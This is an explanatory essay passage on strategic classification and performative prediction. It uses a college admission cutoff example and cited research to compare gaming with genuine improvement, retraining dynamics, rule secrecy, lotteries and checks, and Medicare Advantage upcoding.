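A software company notices that good programmers contribute more to open-source projects. It starts to favour applicants with many contributions, and people respond by contributing more. Whether they become better programmers depends on why skill and contributions were linked. If people learn by contributing, the rule improves their skill. If skilled people contribute because they enjoy it, the rule produces more contributions but no more skill. The company can't tell which is true from its old records, because they would look the same in either case.

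In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish improvement from gaming. A response is improvement if it increases the quality the rule-maker wants more of, and gaming if it changes only the decision. They prove that anyone with a reliable method for designing rules that produce improvement could use it to discover which features cause which. Designing such rules is therefore at least as hard as working out cause and effect, and past correlations are not generally enough for that.

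A rule can encourage a desired quality without relying only on signs that cause it, and relying only on such signs doesn't guarantee that the rule will work. A test score doesn't cause knowledge, yet a test can make people learn if studying is the easiest way to pass. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind. Because the result depends on what people find easiest to do, the rule-maker has to understand how hard each response is as well as what it causes.

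If coaching at the college taught some of the course, a cutoff of 70 might be too strict, since some applicants who started below 60 would have become suitable. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a single score, the best cutoff then lies between the one for people who don't respond (here 60) and the one for people who only manipulate (here 70). But they assume that someone who raises a score to 65 becomes as likely to succeed as people who already had 65. Miller and colleagues argue that a rule-maker cannot take this for granted.

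### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

The college could adjust the cutoff each year to fit the previous year's results instead of predicting how people will respond. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general theory of this process in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the data it is supposed to predict.

This example uses the first group of 1,000 applicants again and assumes that the college eventually learns which of them could have coped, including those it rejected. The college starts with a cutoff of 60. Everyone who needs coaching buys just enough to reach the cutoff, so 110 applicants score exactly 60.

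| Cutoff | Unsuitable applicants exactly at the cutoff | Suitable applicants exactly at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 10 |
| 61 | 90 | 20 |
| 62 | 80 | 30 |
| 63 | 70 | 40 |
| 64 | 60 | 50 |
| 65 | 50 | 60 |

After the first year, the college sees that most applicants at 60 were unsuitable and raises the cutoff to 61. It does the same each year until the cutoff reaches 65, where most applicants with that score are suitable. According to that year's data, raising it again would exclude 60 good students to keep out 50 bad ones, so the college stops. It never discovers that a cutoff of 70 would make no mistakes, because the data cannot show that the good students would have bought more coaching to reach a higher cutoff.

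The cutoff of 65 is *stable* but not *optimal*. Write D(θ) for the data that appear when the rule is θ, and L(θ′, D(θ)) for the errors that some rule θ′ would make on those data. Then

- θ is stable if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every alternative θ′;
- θ is optimal if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every alternative θ′.

A stable rule is the best one for the data it produces, whereas an optimal rule takes into account that a different rule would produce different data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that the data a stable rule produces cannot refute it. This is only a weak reason to choose a stable rule, since a rumour that a sound bank will fail also can't be refuted by the data if it causes the bank to fail. However, a stable rule that is less accurate may place a smaller burden on genuine members. At 65, the average burden on suitable applicants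 is £1,000 lower than at 70.

Retraining converges on a stable rule if people's behaviour changes only a little when the rule does. If moving the rule by one unit moves the next best-fitting rule by half a unit, a first change of eight units leads to changes of four, two, one and so on. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the usual condition is that the data must not shift much relative to the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply errors increase as a rule moves away from the best fit. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey with the same main title as the original paper, describes a similar result, that retraining AI models partly on their own output converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

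A cutoff does not meet this condition, because a tiny change in it can make people give up entirely. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the retrained rule alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen to an exam board that uses past data to decide whether to check doctors' letters. Nobody forges a letter while the board is checking, so the checks look unnecessary and the board stops them, after which forgeries return.

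The college's stable cutoff can also disappear if some applicants never respond to it. Suppose one applicant in ten at every score never buys coaching. When the cutoff reaches 65, the college finds that it has rejected five suitable people with scores of 60 to 64. It lowers the cutoff to 60 to admit them, but coaching to 60 then becomes worthwhile again, so the college raises the cutoff back to 65 and the cycle repeats. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, proved that no stable rule exists if any randomly chosen fraction of people do not respond and everyone else responds perfectly.

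### Hiding the rule or publishing it

If nobody knew the college's rule or tried to guess it, a cutoff of 60 would classify every applicant correctly and put no burden on them. Secrecy would then be the best policy. But Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy robust, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), applicants who can't see the rule estimate it from the data available to them, so someone with many friends who have applied will usually make a better guess than someone with none.

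Secrecy can also mislead the people a rule is meant to accept. If the college used a cutoff of 60 last year and secretly raises it to 70, applicants may still aim for 60. The 100 suitable people who start between 60 and 69 then buy no coaching, so the college rejects them all. If it had announced the new cutoff, it would have made no mistakes.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a setting in which people can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. They proved that hiding the rule can greatly increase the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes in the worst case, when applicants arrive in the least favourable sequence. The increase can be roughly tenfold if people give each past rule nine-tenths of the weight of the one that followed it. Hiding a rule can therefore hurt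 the person who made it, though the proof does not show that it usually does.

Publishing a rule helps genuine members learn what to show, but it also helps other people appear to qualify. In Kenya, showing people the rule made it less accurate. Keeping a rule secret may deter manipulation, but it leaves honest people without advice on how to qualify, as happened to applicants for aid in Colombia.

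### Weights, lotteries, checks and smaller rewards

The researchers in Kenya limited the damage by giving less weight to signs that people could easily change. A social network that ranks pages could likewise give little weight to likes, which are easy to buy, but it would lose whatever information honest likes provide about a page.

A lottery can address a different problem, the unequal treatment of applicants who are nearly equally able. With a fixed cutoff of 70, an applicant at 60 can get a place through coaching and one at 59 cannot. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved that fixed cutoffs always create such jumps under fairly general conditions, and that a suitable random cutoff can avoid them. If the college drew each applicant's cutoff at random between 65 and 75 and announced it before coaching began, the applicant at 60 would have a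 50 per cent chance of a place and the one at 59 a 40 per cent chance. The college would make about 25 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, whereas the fixed cutoff would produce none. It would also have to tell some suitable applicants that they had been unlucky, which may be harder to defend than a fixed cutoff.

Checks can protect accuracy without making genuine members pay for coaching. Suppose the college keeps the cutoff at 60 and retests half the successful applicants with a test that reveals their uncoached scores. Cheating now secures a place only half the time, so applicants will spend at most £5,000 on coaching to cheat. Only the 50 applicants with uncoached scores of 55 to 59 try it, and about 25 get in. Fining those caught £10,000 would remove the incentive.

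Real checks cost money and make mistakes, and a heavy fine would be cruel if the retest were as unreliable as the tests for faked ADHD. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models institutions and the people they judge as gradually adopting whichever strategies work best. In this model, better detection of gaming still reduced the burden on users, and without it institutions tended to become strict. When perfect detection was impossible, telling rejected people how they could really improve also helped. Faster retraining sometimes led to a worse state, in which unqualified people mostly gamed the rule. The model contains no data on how people behave, so these results are possibilities to look for rather than forecasts.

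Another option is to make acceptance worth less. If a place at the college were worth £5,000, nobody would buy more than five points, and a cutoff of 65 would keep out everyone unsuitable. Exam boards can do something similar by giving everyone ample time. But reducing a benefit that provides food or safety would harm the people who need it.

Changing the stakes can also offset differences between groups. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) study people who consider how an algorithm will classify them when they choose how to act, such as whether to comply with a regulation. They proved that a rule-maker can make error rates equal across groups and also make a decision equally informative about members of each group. But this may require different rewards or penalties for people who receive the same decision, which many people would consider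 unfair in itself.

### Discounting everyone's score in Medicare Advantage

A rule-maker who knows that people inflate their scores can let them and subtract the average inflation afterwards. The US government does this with private health insurers. Medicare, its insurance programme for older and disabled people, lets members choose a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays insurers more for sicker members, using a risk score based largely on each member's recorded diagnoses. Insurers therefore have a reason to record every diagnosis they can find. Doctors in ordinary Medicare have less reason to, because the programme pays most of them for the treatment they provide.

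A higher score in a private plan might only mean that sicker people had joined it. In *Upcoding* (2020), the economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton avoided this problem by studying everyone on Medicare in a county, whether in ordinary Medicare or a private plan. If people only move from one to the other, the group's average health stays the same, so its average score should too. But the average score rose as more people joined private plans. Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans' members had scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in ordinary Medicare. This is evidence from real behaviour, but it does not show how many of the extra diagnoses were false. Many may have been true conditions that a doctor in ordinary Medicare would not have recorded.

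By law, the government reduces private plans' scores by at least 5.9 per cent to compensate. In March 2025, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that scores were about 16 per cent too high before this reduction, and that the remaining excess would add about $40 billion to that year's payments.

A larger reduction would save money, but the government would still pay more to insurers that inflate their members' scores more. Suppose two insurers have equally healthy members, for whom the government should pay $1,000 a month each. One inflates their scores by 16 per cent and the other by 4 per cent. The 5.9 per cent reduction leaves the first with $1,092 per member and the second with $979. If the government increased the reduction until the average payment was right, the first would still get too much and the second would get even less than it does now.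 A single insurer also has little effect on the average, so it gains by recording more diagnoses however large the reduction is, and the more restrained insurer has to copy its competitor or accept lower payments.

Between 2024 and 2026, the government also phased in a new formula that removed extra payments for some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often, including certain forms of malnutrition. The change gives less weight to signs that are easy to produce and has probably reduced the excess since the 2025 estimate. However, insurers whose members really have those conditions also lose the extra payments.

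### People who do not respond perfectly

The standard model assumes that people know the rule, judge correctly what changing would take, and change exactly as much as they need to. If all the college's applicants did this when the cutoff was 70, nobody would score between 60 and 69, and many would score exactly 70. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for such patterns in earlier studies. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Restaurants' ratings on Yelp showed no jump at the points where the review site rounds up to the next half star.

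This is only moderately strong evidence, because lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information. The exception, New York's high-school exit exams, is more informative. Scores jumped at the pass mark because teachers adjusted marks, and the jump disappeared after the state changed the grading procedure. In Colombia, too, the sharp jump in poverty scores appeared where officials knew the formula and could change the answers. The assumption of perfect response seems to describe insiders who control the record better than the people the record is about.

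A rule can be too harsh if its designer assumes that people respond to it perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, among a broad range of models in which nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth, this assumption leads designers to choose the rule with the highest social burden. They propose a model in which each person aims at a slightly wrong cutoff. This smooths out the overall response, so stable rules exist again and the best cutoff is less strict.

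Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, consider more systematic errors. People often feel losses more strongly than gains. If the college's applicants felt each pound spent as strongly as two pounds gained, they would buy at most five points, and a cutoff of 70 would exclude 50 suitable students to prevent coaching that nobody would buy. People may also exaggerate their chances or fear rejection so much that they change more than the model predicts, and a rule designed for rational applicants then lets in too many. The researchers proved that either error can reduce accuracy. They cite two studies from 2025, led by Ebrahimi and Xie, as evidence that people behave differently from the standard model.

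Limited knowledge also affects rules meant to encourage improvement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's question to people who may not understand the rule or what causes what. A student who doesn't realise that studying will improve both her test and her homework may choose to cheat, even if the teacher has weighted the two well.

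People may copy someone who succeeded instead of calculating for themselves. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026), applicants try to resemble similar people whom the rule has accepted, so their behaviour depends on whom they can see as well as on the rule. The paper proves that the standard model can't represent this, and its method for limiting the resulting distortions simulates the imitation. Couto and colleagues describe earlier models in which imitation reduced accuracy less than individual calculation did. The effect probably depends on whom people copy. An applicant who copies a friend with a score of 80 will buy more coaching than he needs, while one who knows no successful applicant may buy none.

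People can also get better at responding over time. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Since a rule-maker can rarely predict how fast such advice will spread, Milli and colleagues suggest starting with the cutoff that would be used if nobody responded, then raising it gradually. This spares genuine members an unnecessary burden while few people know how to game the rule. The rule-maker would still have to consider how people will respond to the next cutoff, or it may stop raising the cutoff too early, as the college did at 65.
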